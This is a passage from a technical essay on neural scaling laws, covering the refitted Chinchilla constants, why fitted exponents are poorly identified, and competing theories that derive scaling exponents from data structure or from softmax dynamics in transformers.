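Zhao and Ren took their data from *Chinchilla Scaling*, the replication attempt by researchers at Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI. The Epoch researchers did not have the original measurements, so they recovered them from a published chart. The position of each dot gave the model's size and compute, and its colour gave the loss to within about 0.01. They excluded five outliers, which were models trained on very few tokens for their size, and fitted the Chinchilla formula to the other 240 runs.

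| Constant | Published | Refitted |
|---|---|---|
| Floor, E | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| Parameter coefficient, A | 406 | 482 |
| Parameter exponent, α | 0.34 | 0.35 |
| Data coefficient, B | 411 | 2,085 |
| Data exponent, β | 0.28 | 0.37 |

The team found two errors behind the published values. Hoffmann and colleagues had rounded the data exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data term by about 13 percent at 100 billion tokens. They had also averaged the fitting errors over the runs instead of adding them. This made the numbers so small that the fitting program stopped before finding the best curve, as one of the lead authors confirmed. The early stop also explains why they reported a range of only 0.454 to 0.455 for the exponent a. Epoch AI calculated that such precision would have required about 600,000 training runs, but Hoffmann and colleagues probably had fewer than 500.

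The refit supports the original study's main conclusion. At Chinchilla's scale, the published constants imply an optimum of about 70 tokens per parameter, although Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla on 20. The refitted constants imply about 20, in line with the original study's other two methods.

The revision matters a great deal for long-range forecasts, however. Chinchilla's loss is 1.94 by the published constants and 1.97 by the refitted ones. For a model with 100 times the parameters and 100 times the tokens, the figures are 1.75 and 1.85. The refitted constants put the floor at 1.82, so no amount of compute would bring the loss down to 1.75. They also make the loss above the floor fall faster, so that halving it takes about 49 times the compute instead of 91 times.

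### Why many curves fit the same data

The exponents in a scaling law are often poorly identifiable, meaning that the data do not determine their values well, because changes in the floor, coefficient and exponent can offset one another. Over a narrow range of model sizes, the measurements mainly show the height and slope of the loss curve. Two numbers cannot determine three constants, so the fit also depends on how much the curve bends, which is slight and easily hidden by noise.

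The effect of the floor follows from the formula. If L = E + A/N^α, then on log-log axes the total loss falls with a slope of

α × (L − E) / L

With an exponent of 0.34 and a floor of 1.69, this slope is 0.15 where the loss is 3.0 and 0.08 where it is 2.2. Fitting a straight line without a floor gives some average of these slopes, and the average depends on which models are in the sample. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) shows that leaving out the floor changed the fitted exponent by nearly a factor of two for six models from Pythia, an open suite of language models.

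Including a floor improves the fit, but the fitted value may still be wrong. *A Differential Theory of Quality-Resource Trade-offs for AI Model Selection* (2026) argues that the floor and the shape of the curve are one degree of freedom. For language, the fitted E is therefore weak evidence about how unpredictable text is.

Adding constants to a scaling formula can make its forecasts worse. Zhao and Ren fitted three formulas to the losses of the five smallest Pythia models, which have 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, and used them to predict the losses of three larger ones, with up to 12 billion. The losses are from LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage.

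| Formula | Error on the five small models | Error on the three larger models |
|---|---|---|
| Two constants, no floor | 4.7% | 22.0% |
| Three constants, with a floor | 2.7% | 5.9% |
| Five constants, with extra correction terms | 2.1% | 33.4% |

The formula that fitted the small models best gave the worst forecast. Zhao and Ren conclude that training more models within the same narrow range helps little, and that it is better to widen the gap between the smallest and largest pilot models. Laws with more variables have the same problem. *Don't Stop Long-Context Continual Pre-Training Too Early* (2026) fits a formula with seven constants to 100 training configurations, but still warns that very different constants can give similar predictions over the observed range. In *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026), 400 new attempts at a fit produced a wide range of solutions with different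 coefficients and exponents but almost the same quality of fit.

Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, measured how much this ambiguity affects forecasts. In an artificial example, they found two curves with fitting errors within 1 percent of the lowest possible. At 300 times the range of the data, the curves differed by a factor of 75 in the compute needed to reach a given loss.

They then ran the usual fitting procedure on four sets of real training runs, including the reconstructed Chinchilla data, and searched for other curves that matched each set at least as well. The curves' estimates of the compute needed to reach a target loss differed by factors of 14 to 146. These factors are large partly because loss curves are flat. If the excess loss falls with a compute exponent of 0.154, as the published Chinchilla constants imply, a 14-fold difference in compute changes the excess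 by a factor of 1.5, and a 146-fold difference changes it by about 2.2.

Some of the disagreement came from the fitting program rather than the data. To check this, Mlodozeniec and Frei developed a method that divides the possible constants into regions, calculates the best fit each region could contain, and discards any region that can't beat the best fit found so far. They found that the usual procedure had left fitting errors 2 to 180 percent above the minimum. A more thorough search usually narrows the range of forecasts, but the artificial example shows that curves very close to the optimum can still diverge.

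One of the four sets came from Delphi, whose registered forecast over a 300-fold gap in compute was accurate to within 0.2 percent. An accurate forecast therefore does not show that the data allowed only one curve. It may also reflect good judgement in designing the pilot runs and choosing how to fit them.

The choice of formula adds more uncertainty. The Chinchilla formula assumes that additional data lowers the loss by the same amount regardless of model size. *Skaling* (2026) raises the sum of the two penalty terms to a power below 1, so larger models gain more from the same data. The two formulas can look almost the same in a simple check of how loss changes with each resource separately.

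*SLDBench v2* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well AI agents can find scaling laws from records of past experiments. It scored predictions for larger runs with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than the average of the true values. The test used only the 30 of 60 eligible cases in which a standard power law scored 0.8 or less. Eight agent systems, given all the smaller-scale results and free to choose any formula, reached median scores of 0.72 to 0.75, compared with 0.46 for the power law. The selection of cases put the power law at a disadvantage, and many of the cases concern accuracy on tasks rather than loss. Even so, the power law has no special status as a predictor in these cases.

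When the agents had to pay for each experiment out of a simulated account, their median scores fell to between 0.24 and 0.57. They tended to buy cheap experiments, which often could not distinguish between rival laws whose predictions diverge only at large scale. Agents that bought every experiment did about as well as those given all the data at the start.

### Do revised constants count against the law?

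One reply is that early measurements of real constants also changed. In 1929 Edwin Hubble estimated that galaxies recede about 500 kilometres per second faster for every megaparsec of distance. The modern figure is about 70. Hubble had badly underestimated the distances, but he was right that speed is proportional to distance. Similarly, the gap between the exponents 0.73 and 0.50 mostly closes once researchers count parameters and tune their runs consistently. That would be surprising if the exponent were only a product of the procedure used to estimate it.

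Some conclusions also depend little on the exact constants. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found that the original advice on how to divide compute between parameters and tokens held up under various changes to the analysis. Such advice can tolerate errors partly because the loss changes little near the best allocation. The refitted constants imply that a version of Chinchilla with half the parameters and twice the tokens would have a loss only about 0.005 nats higher.

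The comparison with Hubble is limited because astronomers expect a single value for his constant, while the exponent for the best model size may really differ from one dataset to another. Zhao and Ren, for example, cite estimates of 0.52 to 0.58 on filtered text. If exponents come from the structure of the data, we should expect such differences. Liu and Gore (2026) argue in *Neural Scaling Universality* that generic mechanisms fix the exponents instead, in which case better measurement should remove much of the variation.

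Poor identifiability also makes these theories' predictions hard to test. Suppose a theory predicts a data exponent of one-third. That is less than two standard errors from the refitted Chinchilla value of 0.37, which has a standard error of 0.02. The published value was 0.28 because the fitting program stopped too early, so someone relying on that value could have rejected a correct theory.

The descriptive view is more convincing as a warning against reading too much into a fitted exponent than as a claim that there is nothing to explain. It does not explain why translation, images and speech all give approximate power laws, and neither do the errors that researchers have found in particular fits.

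### What a descriptive fit supports

Someone who treats scaling laws as descriptions can still forecast a larger model's loss if the architecture, data and tokenizer stay the same and the developers tune the training settings equally well at each size. The forecast should also extrapolate no further than similar forecasts that have succeeded. Those successes give inductive support for the new forecast, just as people had good reason to rely on Boyle's law at ordinary pressures before anyone had derived it.

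The evidence on identifiability suggests that an analyst making such a forecast should spread the pilot runs over as wide a range of scales as the budget allows, hold out the largest ones as a test, and report the range of predictions from all the curves that fit almost equally well. A developer deciding whether to pay for a training run needs to know whether those predictions differ by 0.01 nats or 0.1 nats.

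On this view, the fit alone does not support a forecast for a new training recipe or a claim that loss can never fall below the fitted floor. It also does not show how far the trend will continue. Forecasts over a 300-fold increase in compute have worked, but an analyst cannot infer from the fitted curve whether a forecast over a 30,000-fold increase would work, because the curve does not identify what would end the trend.

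## The view that the exponents come from the structure of the data

The main alternative to treating scaling laws as bare descriptions is to derive their exponents from the structure of the data. Images and text contain a few coarse or common patterns and many fine or rare ones. If a network learns roughly from the coarse or common patterns to the fine or rare ones, its remaining loss comes from the patterns it has not yet learned, and the exponent depends on how quickly those patterns become finer or rarer. These theories differ in their definition of a pattern, but most rely on a property of the data that researchers could, in principle, measure without plotting a loss curve.

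### Dividing up a surface

A colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers, but most combinations of those numbers produce images that look like static. Researchers often suppose that real photographs lie close to a curved surface with far fewer dimensions, called the data manifold. Its dimension, d, is the number of independent ways one example can change gradually into others.

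Sharma and Kaplan (2020), in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, derive an exponent from d. They treat a network with N parameters as if it divided the surface into N small cells and made a simple prediction in each. If the whole surface has a volume of 1 and each cell has width s, there are s^(−d) cells, so

s = N^(−1/d)

Within a cell, a constant prediction misses a smoothly varying target by an amount proportional to s. A prediction that can slope with the target misses by only s². Networks built from ReLU units, which turn negative inputs into zero and leave positive ones unchanged, make sloping predictions. Close to the right answer, the loss grows as the square of the miss, both for squared error and for the loss of a language model. The excess loss is therefore proportional to s⁴:

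excess loss ∝ N^(−4/d)

In ten dimensions, halving the width of the cells takes 1,024 times as many parameters and cuts the excess loss 16-fold. When the dimension d is large, even a huge increase in parameters narrows the cells only modestly, which may also be why power laws extend over so many orders of magnitude.

To test the formula, Sharma and Kaplan trained "student" networks of various sizes to imitate random "teacher" networks with 2 to 19 inputs. They estimated d from the students' internal activations by comparing each point's distances to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. The second-nearest is more than twice as far away as the nearest in a quarter of cases in two dimensions, but in only about one in a thousand in ten dimensions. Across the teachers, 4 divided by the fitted exponent was close to the measured dimension. A simple image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a standard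 set of small photographs, also fitted the formula quite well.

4/d is a lower limit on the exponent, because a network can exploit any simple structure in its target. In one experiment, the teacher added the output of a three-input network to that of a six-input network. The measured dimension was about the sum of the two networks' dimensions, but the exponent matched the six-input network alone. The students had apparently learned each part separately.

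For language, the formula gives only a loose limit. The parameter exponent of 0.076 that Kaplan and colleagues found implies about 53 dimensions. Sharma and Kaplan measured at least 90 in a small version of GPT-2, which puts the lower limit on the exponent at 0.044. They warn that their method is reliable only up to about 20 dimensions and usually underestimates beyond that. When they measured the tokens of a single passage rather than of many texts, they found only about 7 dimensions, so one number may not describe text at every scale. The formula describes excess loss, and using an exponent for excess loss makes the mismatch larger. The refitted Chinchilla value of 0.35, though from different text, would imply 11 dimensions.

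Zhao and Ren derive a more general version, in which the exponent also depends on how smooth the target is and how well the network reuses its parameters across cells. This is more realistic but harder to test, since a theorist could adjust either quantity to match the observed slope.

### When the data matter and when they do not

The exponent depends on the data only under some conditions. In *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws*, Bahri, Dyer and colleagues (2021) distinguish four cases, based on which resource grows and which one limits performance. In each case, they consider how fast the loss approaches the value it would have if the growing resource were infinite.

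| What grows | The other resource | Source of the remaining gap | Exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Small model | Chance differences between training sets | 1 |
| Width of the network | Small dataset | Chance differences between networks | 1 |
| Data | Very large model | Distance from a new example to the nearest training example | Proportional to 1/d |
| Parameters | Very large dataset | Width of the cells | Proportional to 1/d |

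In the first two rows, the gap comes from random variation, and the variance of an average over D examples falls as 1/D whatever the examples are. The last two rows follow from the geometric argument, because D points scattered over a d-dimensional surface lie about D^(−1/d) apart. Language models have exponents well below 1, which suggests that they belong in the last two rows.

Bahri and colleagues also found that adding noise to the images or switching to another dataset changed the exponent considerably, while merging the classifier's categories into broader ones did not. This supports the idea that the exponent depends on the structure of the inputs. However, they found no clear relation between the exponent and the measured dimension for two common types of image classifier on standard datasets. Their evidence is therefore stronger for the claim that the data affect the exponent than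 for the formula 4/d.

### Directions of variation

We can also describe a dataset by how much it varies in different directions. For a set of images, we can find the direction in the space of pixel values along which the images vary most, then the direction at right angles to it along which they vary most, and so on. The variance along each direction is an eigenvalue of the data's covariance matrix. The list of eigenvalues, from largest to smallest, is the spectrum.

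Maloney, Roberts and Sully (2022), in *A Solvable Model of Neural Scaling Laws*, plotted the spectra of CIFAR-10 and of WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, after converting each token into 768 numbers. In both, the variance along the ith direction falls roughly as i^(−(1+a)) from about the tenth direction onwards. There is no gap that would separate a few informative directions from noise. If a model has learned the N largest directions, the variance it misses is approximately

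Σ i^(−(1+a)) over all i > N ≈ N^(−a) / a

so the excess loss is a power law with exponent a. The team's summary is "power-law in, power-law out". Data with no correlations between features do not produce a scaling law in their analysis.

The full calculation is harder, because a real model has to discover the directions from examples. Maloney and colleagues assumed data with M directions of variation, passed D examples through N random features, and fitted a linear regression to the results. With a suitable penalty on large weights, the loss is close to

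L ∝ (1/N + 1/D)^a − (1/M)^a

N and D enter this formula with the same exponent, a, so it is best to increase them in equal proportion. Hoffmann and colleagues reached the same conclusion for language models by experiment.

M limits the range of the power law. If a is 0.3 and N equals D, the loss is 10 percent below a pure power law when N is a thousandth of M, and 41 percent below it when N is a tenth of M. Once the model has covered all M directions, making it larger stops helping. Maloney and colleagues saw no sign of this limit in the language models of 2022, and suggested fitting the formula to larger models to find M for text.

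Photographs stored as 3,072 numbers can vary in at most 3,072 directions, yet classifiers keep improving with more features than that. Maloney and colleagues found that a nonlinear layer can extend the power law to more directions, but a linear layer cannot. *Power-Law Spectrum of the Random Feature Model* (Paquette, Xiao and Zhu, 2026) proves that one random layer preserves the exponent, apart from a slowly varying logarithmic factor. The proof covers Gaussian data and units that compute a polynomial, and the paper's experiments suggest that the result holds more widely.

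Trained networks preserve the exponent less well. Paquette and colleagues measured the spectrum of CIFAR-10 at each layer of three kinds of network and found an approximate power law in every layer, but the slope drifted. It was −1.35 for the images and between −1.40 and −1.53 for the last layers of the trained networks. They point out that the logarithmic factor alone can cause a drift of this size. But in the model of Maloney and colleagues, the same change would raise the loss exponent from 0.35 to between 0.40 and 0.53. Halving the excess loss would then take between 4 and 6 times as much data, instead of about 7 times. A forecaster would therefore need more than the spectrum of the raw data.

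The geometric and spectral theories are closely related. Bahri and colleagues show that, for smooth functions on a *d*-dimensional surface, the spectrum is typically a power law with *a* proportional to 1/*d*. When *d* is large, the spectrum falls slowly, and both theories predict a shallow loss curve.

### Skills learned one at a time

*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes learning as acquiring a long list of separate facts and skills, rather than as gradual refinement. A network has either learned a given item or not, and it learns the items that are useful most often first. The paper assumes that the kth item helps with a fraction of predictions proportional to k^(−(a+1)), and that learning any item lowers the loss by the same amount on the predictions where it helps.

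After a network has learned n items, its excess loss comes from the items it has not learned. Adding up their frequencies gives the same sum as in the spectral theory, so the excess loss is proportional to n^(−a). If every item takes up the same number of parameters, n grows in proportion to N, and the parameter exponent is a.

Data work differently, because rare skills appear in few examples. Suppose that a network needs τ examples of a skill to learn it. In a dataset of D examples, the last skill it can learn satisfies

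D × n^(−(a+1)) ∝ τ, so n ∝ D^(1/(a+1))

Substituting this into n^(−a) gives a data exponent of a/(1 + a). For a = 0.5, the parameter exponent is 0.5 and the data exponent is one-third. The table shows the resources needed to learn more skills in this case, relative to those needed to learn 100.

| Skills learned | Parameters | Data | Excess loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 400 | 4 | 8 | 0.5 |
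| 1,600 | 16 | 64 | 0.25 |

Learning 400 skills instead of 100 takes four times the parameters but eight times the data, because the 400th skill appears one-eighth as often as the 100th.

Michaud and colleagues built an artificial task with this structure. It has 500 subtasks, each of which requires the network to determine whether three particular bits contain an odd or even number of ones. Small networks learned most subtasks abruptly, at different points, and the average loss fell smoothly as a power law. The theory predicted the exponents only roughly. With *a* set to 0.4, it predicts an exponent of 0.29 for the number of training steps, but the measured exponent was 0.45 because the networks learned rare subtasks faster than expected.

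Testing the theory on language requires a list of the skills used to predict text. Michaud and colleagues looked for these skills by grouping 10,000 tokens that a small language model predicted well. They put two tokens in the same group if improving the prediction of either would change the model's parameters in a similar way. Many groups matched a recognizable skill, such as continuing a sequence of numbers. Larger models from the same family had a parameter exponent of 0.083, so under the theory a log-log plot of group size against rank should have had a slope of −1.08. The measured slope was −1.24.

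Michaud and colleagues put the uncertainty of this slope at 0.2 or more, so the result agrees with the theory, but even an uncertainty of 0.2 allows any value of a from 0.04 to 0.44. That range covers nearly every exponent reported for language models. On the artificial task, where the true slope was −1.4, the same method gave −1.1. In real text, predictions of most tokens improved gradually as models grew. The theory can explain this if each prediction depends on many skills, but Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that a smooth process might be a simpler explanation.

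Zhao and Ren drop the assumption that a feature matters only in proportion to how often it is useful. Suppose that the loss from lacking the kth feature falls as k^(−u), its frequency falls as k^(−v), and the model learns it from a single example. The data exponent is then (u − 1)/v. Setting both u and v to a + 1 gives Michaud and colleagues' result. If rare features matter more relative to their frequency than common ones do, u is smaller than v and the curve is shallower.

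### Clusters that produce both cases

These theories assume a power law in the data and derive one in the loss. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (Brill, 2024) uses percolation theory to try to explain why the data would have a power law at all. Percolation theory is a branch of physics that describes the clusters that form when neighbouring points on a grid are linked at random.

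In Brill's model, each point on a grid is a possible input, and two neighbouring points are linked if the same rule works for both. Linked points form clusters. When the fraction of neighbours that are linked, p, is below a critical value, every cluster is finite. Above that value, one cluster spreads across the whole grid. At the critical value, there are clusters of every size.

This makes the two earlier theories separate regimes. Well above the critical value, one huge cluster dominates, and the network has to approximate a single surface, as in Sharma and Kaplan's theory. Near or below the critical value, there are many separate clusters, each acting as a skill. If each cluster is easy to model once the network starts learning it, the loss depends on how many clusters the network has learned, as Michaud and colleagues suppose. If the clusters are hard to model, the geometric exponent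 applies again.

Brill also explains why real datasets might lie near the critical value. A dataset far below it is close to random, so a network could only memorize it. In a dataset far above it, the right answer depends on too many variables at once for a network to learn it in practice. People choose to train on data between these extremes.

In percolation theory, for grids with six or more dimensions at the critical value, the number of clusters of size s falls as s^(−5/2), and each large cluster is effectively four-dimensional. Brill derives a = 1 from this, which gives a parameter exponent of 1 and a data exponent of 1/2 if the network can model each cluster easily. Brill's simulations matched the theory, but they used a nearest-neighbour predictor instead of a neural network. For this weaker predictor, the theory gives a parameter exponent of about 1/2, so the simulations did not test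 the value of 1.

The theory predicts exponents of 1 for parameters and 1/2 for data, but the refitted Chinchilla exponents are lower, at 0.35 and 0.37. Brill takes the low data exponent as a sign that language models could still learn more efficiently. The predicted parameter exponent depends on how one counts a network's degrees of freedom. It drops from 1 to 0.39 if they grow with the width of the network's layers instead of with its number of parameters. Having a possible explanation for each mismatch makes the theory hard to refute.

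The value a = 1 also depends on a debatable step, in which Brill ranks the clusters by the share of points that lie in clusters at least as large. Ranking them by a plain count instead gives sizes that fall as k^(−2/3), too slowly to produce a power-law loss in this way. The predicted values are also the same for every high-dimensional dataset near the critical value, so this regime can hardly account for exponents that differ between datasets.

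### An exponent from the statistics of text

None of these theories has accurately predicted a language model's exponent from measurements of text. In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) present what they call the first theory to do so when data are the only bottleneck. In their account, more data let a model use words further back in the text.

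They start from two properties of the text. One is how much extra context helps. H_n is the entropy of the next token given the previous n tokens, which is the lowest loss that any predictor could reach with that much context. It falls towards a limit, H_∞, with diminishing returns:

H_n − H_∞ ∝ n^(−γ)

The other is how strongly tokens n places apart depend on each other. For every pair of tokens, one counts how often they occur at that distance and subtracts the frequency expected by chance. This produces a large table for each distance, and the strength of its strongest pattern (its largest singular value) falls as

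correlation ∝ n^(−β)

This β is again unrelated to the exponents that share its name in earlier formulas.

A model has to learn these correlations from D training tokens, and any count from a finite sample is noisy. The share of heads in D coin tosses typically differs from one half by an amount proportional to D^(−1/2), and the same applies to the frequencies of token pairs. A correlation stands out only if it is stronger than this noise:

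n^(−β) > D^(−1/2), or n < D^(1/(2β))

The longest distance that satisfies this condition is the usable horizon. Cagnetta and colleagues assume that the model gains nothing from tokens beyond the horizon and quickly learns to use those within it. Its loss is then close to the entropy at the horizon, and putting n = D^(1/(2β)) into the formula for entropy gives

excess loss ∝ D^(−γ/(2β))

With the values measured for TinyStories, a collection of simple stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, 100 times as much data makes the horizon about 14 times longer. With an entropy exponent of 0.325, this longer horizon reduces the excess loss to 43 percent of its earlier value.

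The theory depends on the assumption of quick learning within the horizon. If the loss from poor use of nearby tokens fell more slowly than D^(−γ/(2β)), that loss would set the slope instead. Cagnetta and colleagues expect this in shallow networks and in methods with fixed features. In their own transformer, which they checked at distances of up to 12 tokens, this part of the loss fell faster than the theory requires.

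### Testing the prediction

Cagnetta and colleagues compared the formula with models they trained from scratch on TinyStories and WikiText. They fitted the slope of the loss curves several times, starting with the smallest datasets and adding larger ones.

| | TinyStories | WikiText |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy exponent, γ | 0.325 ± 0.003 | 0.265 ± 0.016 |
| Correlation exponent, β | 0.88 ± 0.06 | 0.94 ± 0.16 |
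| Predicted data exponent | 0.185 ± 0.013 | 0.141 ± 0.025 |
| Fitted to the first 5 points | 0.177 to 0.195 | 0.132 to 0.155 |
| Fitted to the longest range | 0.149 to 0.175 (12 points) | 0.147 to 0.161 (8 points) |

Both predictions agree with the fits without any tuned constants. For TinyStories, the fitted slope drifts downwards as the fit includes larger datasets, until its range barely overlaps the prediction. Some drift is expected, because the usable horizon eventually approaches the models' maximum context length. The theory also orders the two datasets correctly, although the predicted difference of 0.044 is only about 1.6 times its standard error.

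A more detailed test uses a separate loss curve for predictions from each number of context tokens, n. These curves have different heights and start to fall at different amounts of data. According to the theory, they should coincide after dividing the amount of data by n^(2β) and multiplying the loss by n^γ, as the curves for different fluids do in Guggenheim's plot. On both datasets, the rescaled curves fall close to a single line, and the match usually gets visibly worse for values of β outside the measured range.

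The one exception is a LLaMA-style transformer trained on TinyStories, whose curves line up best with β between 0.6 and 0.7, well below the measured 0.88. A β of 0.65 would imply a data exponent of 0.25, but the model's overall loss curve agrees with 0.185. Cagnetta and colleagues do not explain the discrepancy.

Their measurement of γ is less independent than their measurement of β. The team could find β by counting token pairs, but most long sequences occur only once, so they had to estimate H_n from the losses of trained models. This is not circular, because γ describes how loss falls with context in one well-trained model, while the prediction concerns how loss falls with data across many models. Several architectures also gave consistent values. But an analyst needs a good model of a corpus before applying the formula to it. For WikiText, so few of the losses had settled that the central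 estimate of γ comes from only three points.

Cagnetta and colleagues also fitted straight lines to the total loss, both to estimate γ and to measure the slopes of the loss curves. Any floor of irreducible loss flattens both, so the comparison is consistent. But the resulting exponents are not comparable with the Chinchilla data exponent of 0.37, which describes only the loss above the floor.

The largest uncertainty is whether the theory holds at larger scales. Most of the models had about 100 million parameters, and the largest GPT-2-style ones had 600 million. Their usable horizons reached only a few tens of tokens, while developers now train on trillions of tokens with context windows of 100,000 or more. If the WikiText exponent held, 10,000 times the data would extend a horizon of 30 tokens to about 4,000. But the correlations in WikiText follow one power law up to about 32 tokens and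 a different one beyond, and the prediction uses only the first. The theory has therefore passed its tests only at the scale of a few sentences, and the change in power law is a reason to expect a different slope over longer passages.

### How well the theories explain the exponents

| Theory | What someone has to measure | Parameter exponent | Data exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometry | Dimension, d | At least 4/d | At least 4/d |
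| Spectrum | Decay of the eigenvalues, a | a | a |
| Discrete skills | Decay of the skill frequencies, a | a | a/(1 + a) |
| Percolation near the critical value, with easily modelled clusters | Fraction of linked neighbours, p | 1 | 1/2 |
| Language statistics | γ and β | No prediction | γ/(2β) |

Comparing a model's two exponents tests some of these theories without any measurement of the data. Michaud and colleagues noted that the published Chinchilla exponents, 0.34 and 0.28, were slightly closer to their formula, which gives a data exponent of 0.25 for a = 0.34, than to equality. But the refitted exponents are 0.35 and 0.37. For a = 0.35 the formula gives 0.26, which is more than five standard errors below 0.37. The refitted exponents therefore favour the theories in which the two are equal.

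The language-statistics theory comes closest to deriving an exponent from independent measurements. The geometric theory derives one for artificial teachers, but for language it gives only a lower limit on the exponent. Researchers can measure a spectrum directly, but the layers of a trained network alter it. No one yet has a precise way to list the skills in a body of text, and Brill leaves p as a free parameter.

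No theory shows in general why differences between networks should not matter. The closest result to a renormalization argument is a theorem by Paquette and colleagues, in which the choice of polynomial changes the logarithmic factor but not the exponent. In their experiments, replacing Gaussian data with other data of the same covariance changed the height of the spectrum but barely affected its decay. However, these results concern a single random layer. Cagnetta and colleagues state that architecture does not matter if networks learn quickly within the horizon, but they verify this condition by experiment and do not derive it.

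All the theories suggest where a power law should end. Depending on the theory, it could end when the spectrum runs out, when the network has learned every skill, or when the usable horizon reaches the longest context. Sharma and Kaplan add that a surface may be very thin in some directions, and that the slope would change once a network was large enough to resolve them. But nobody has located any of these limits for a large language model, so developers cannot yet use them to predict how much further a trend will run.

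Interventions provide good evidence for this view in artificial settings. Sharma and Kaplan changed the number of inputs, the way a target divides into parts and the power of the error in the loss, and each time the exponent responded roughly as predicted. For real images, Bahri and colleagues showed which changes affect the slope but could not calculate by how much. For language, the evidence is a comparison of two datasets that differ in many ways. A stricter test would be to alter a single corpus, for example by shuffling its sentences to weaken the correlations between distant tokens, and predict the new slope before training any models on the altered text.

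### Forecasting from the data

If this view is right, changing the data should change the slope by a calculable amount. Under the formula of Cagnetta and colleagues, halving the loss takes about 140 times as much data on WikiText and 42 times as much on TinyStories. A developer could use such figures to compare two sources of text without training a full series of models on each. If a generic mechanism instead fixed the exponent at one-third, changing the data would not change the slope.

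The calculation is not yet precise enough for long-range forecasts. Given the stated uncertainty for WikiText, halving the loss could take from 65 to 390 times as much data. A direct fit to pilot runs gives a narrower range, so for now the theory is more useful for checking a fitted exponent than for replacing it.

The theory could also predict a break in the loss curve before training runs show it. If the correlations in a corpus start to fall at a different rate beyond some distance, the loss curve should bend once the usable horizon reaches that distance. A steeper fall in correlations would make the loss curve shallower. Real training sets mix many sources. If each source has its own exponent, the total loss is a sum of power laws, and its slope gradually approaches that of the shallowest one. A developer who fits one straight line to small runs on such a mixture would overestimate how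 much a larger run would reduce the loss.

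## The view that generic mechanisms fix the exponents

In a position paper of June 2026, Liu and Gore, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argue that a language model's scaling exponents come from general features of transformers rather than from the structure of the data, which mainly affects the coefficients. They propose the formula

L = E + c₁/t^(1/3) + c₂/m + c₃/ℓ

Here t is training time, m is the model's width (how many numbers represent each token inside the model) and ℓ is its depth (the number of layers). Each of the last three terms comes from an earlier paper by Liu, Gore and various co-authors, who derived it with a toy model, a network simple enough to analyse.

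### Softmax and the one-third law

A language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, then converts the scores into probabilities using softmax, which raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their sum. If only two tokens are plausible and their scores differ by 1, the higher-scoring token gets a probability of 73 percent. If the scores differ by 5, it gets 99.3 percent. Confident predictions therefore require widely spread scores, which take time to develop during training.

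Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Universal One-third Time Scaling in Learning Peaked Distributions*, studied this with a single layer followed by softmax, like the last step of a language model. A student network learns to reproduce the probabilities that a fixed teacher network assigns. The student's weights soon point in nearly the same direction as the teacher's, and after that they mostly grow. The rest of training depends on one number, the sharpness s, which is the standard deviation of the student's scores.

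Suppose the teacher is much sharper than the student and puts almost all the probability on one option. For most inputs that option is far ahead, and the student is already nearly as confident as the teacher. The remaining loss comes from inputs where the top two options are almost tied. As the student gets sharper, the range of gaps that still count as a near-tie narrows in proportion to 1/s. If the inputs vary continuously, so does the share of inputs in that range, and

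L ∝ 1/s

Gradient descent changes s in proportion to how steeply the loss falls with s, which is 1/s²:

ds/dt ∝ 1/s²

This means s³ grows in proportion to t, so the sharpness s grows as t^(1/3) and the loss falls as t^(−1/3). Halving the loss therefore requires training for eight times as long. The derivation does not require a power law in the data.

The law holds only while the student is sharp enough to strongly favor one output for most inputs, but still much less sharp than the teacher. Outside this window, the loss falls roughly exponentially. For a typical vocabulary, Liu and colleagues put the window's lower edge at a sharpness of about 4.55 and estimate that real text has a sharpness of at least 6.87. That is above the edge, but perhaps only by a factor of 1.5, and the estimate assumes that scores follow a Gaussian distribution.

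Training time here means the sum of the learning rates over all training steps. If developers use each token once and keep the batch size and learning-rate schedule the same, training time is proportional to the number of tokens, D, and the data exponent is also 1/3. But larger runs often use larger batches. If the batch size grew as D^0.4 and the learning rate as the square root of the batch size, the data exponent would be about 0.27. So even on this view, the measured exponent depends somewhat on how developers train their models.

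### Where in the network the law arises

Pythia's developers published copies of each model from many points in training, which lets researchers track its loss over time. Liu and colleagues subtracted a fitted constant for each model and found that the curves for different sizes fell on the same line, with a slope close to 1/3. But the scores in the output layer stopped spreading out partway through training, while the loss kept falling at the same rate. Liu and colleagues suggested that the weights were by then rotating rather than growing.

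*Emergent One-Third Scaling Law as Attention Tries to Concentrate* (Liu, Kangaslahti and Gore, 2026) gives a different explanation. Transformers also use softmax in their attention heads, which set how much weight each earlier token gets. In a toy model with one softmax in the middle and another at the end, the loss followed the one-third law whenever either softmax had to learn peaked distributions. In Pythia and OLMo, another open suite of models, the scores in some attention heads kept growing roughly as t^(1/3) late in training.

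The team then trained a small Pythia model to match the scores of an already trained copy directly, which bypasses the output softmax. If that softmax had been the only bottleneck, learning should have become much faster. Instead, some attention scores kept growing and the error still fell with an exponent of about 1/3. This experiment is stronger evidence than another matching exponent would be, because it removes the suspected cause. The earlier paper predicted the right exponent but apparently placed the main bottleneck in the wrong part of the network.

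Kühn, Thelge and Rosenow (2026), a group in Leipzig, also give the derivation from near-ties in *A Boundary-Layer Mechanism for One-Third Scaling in Online Softmax Classification*. They include the random noise of training on small batches, which the MIT papers leave out, and find that the share of wrong answers falls with the same exponent as the loss if the learning rate is constant.

They also show that the total error on a task may not follow the one-third law even when the error on every subtask does. Suppose that a task consists of many subtasks and that the kth most common has a frequency proportional to k^(−v). The total error then falls with an exponent of 1/3 or 1 − 1/v, whichever is smaller. For v = 1.2 this is 0.17. Since 1 − 1/v is the data exponent from the theory of discrete skills, a generic mechanism sets the slope only if learning rare skills is not slower. Kühn and colleagues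 say that they do not regard the structure of the data as irrelevant.

### Width and overlapping features

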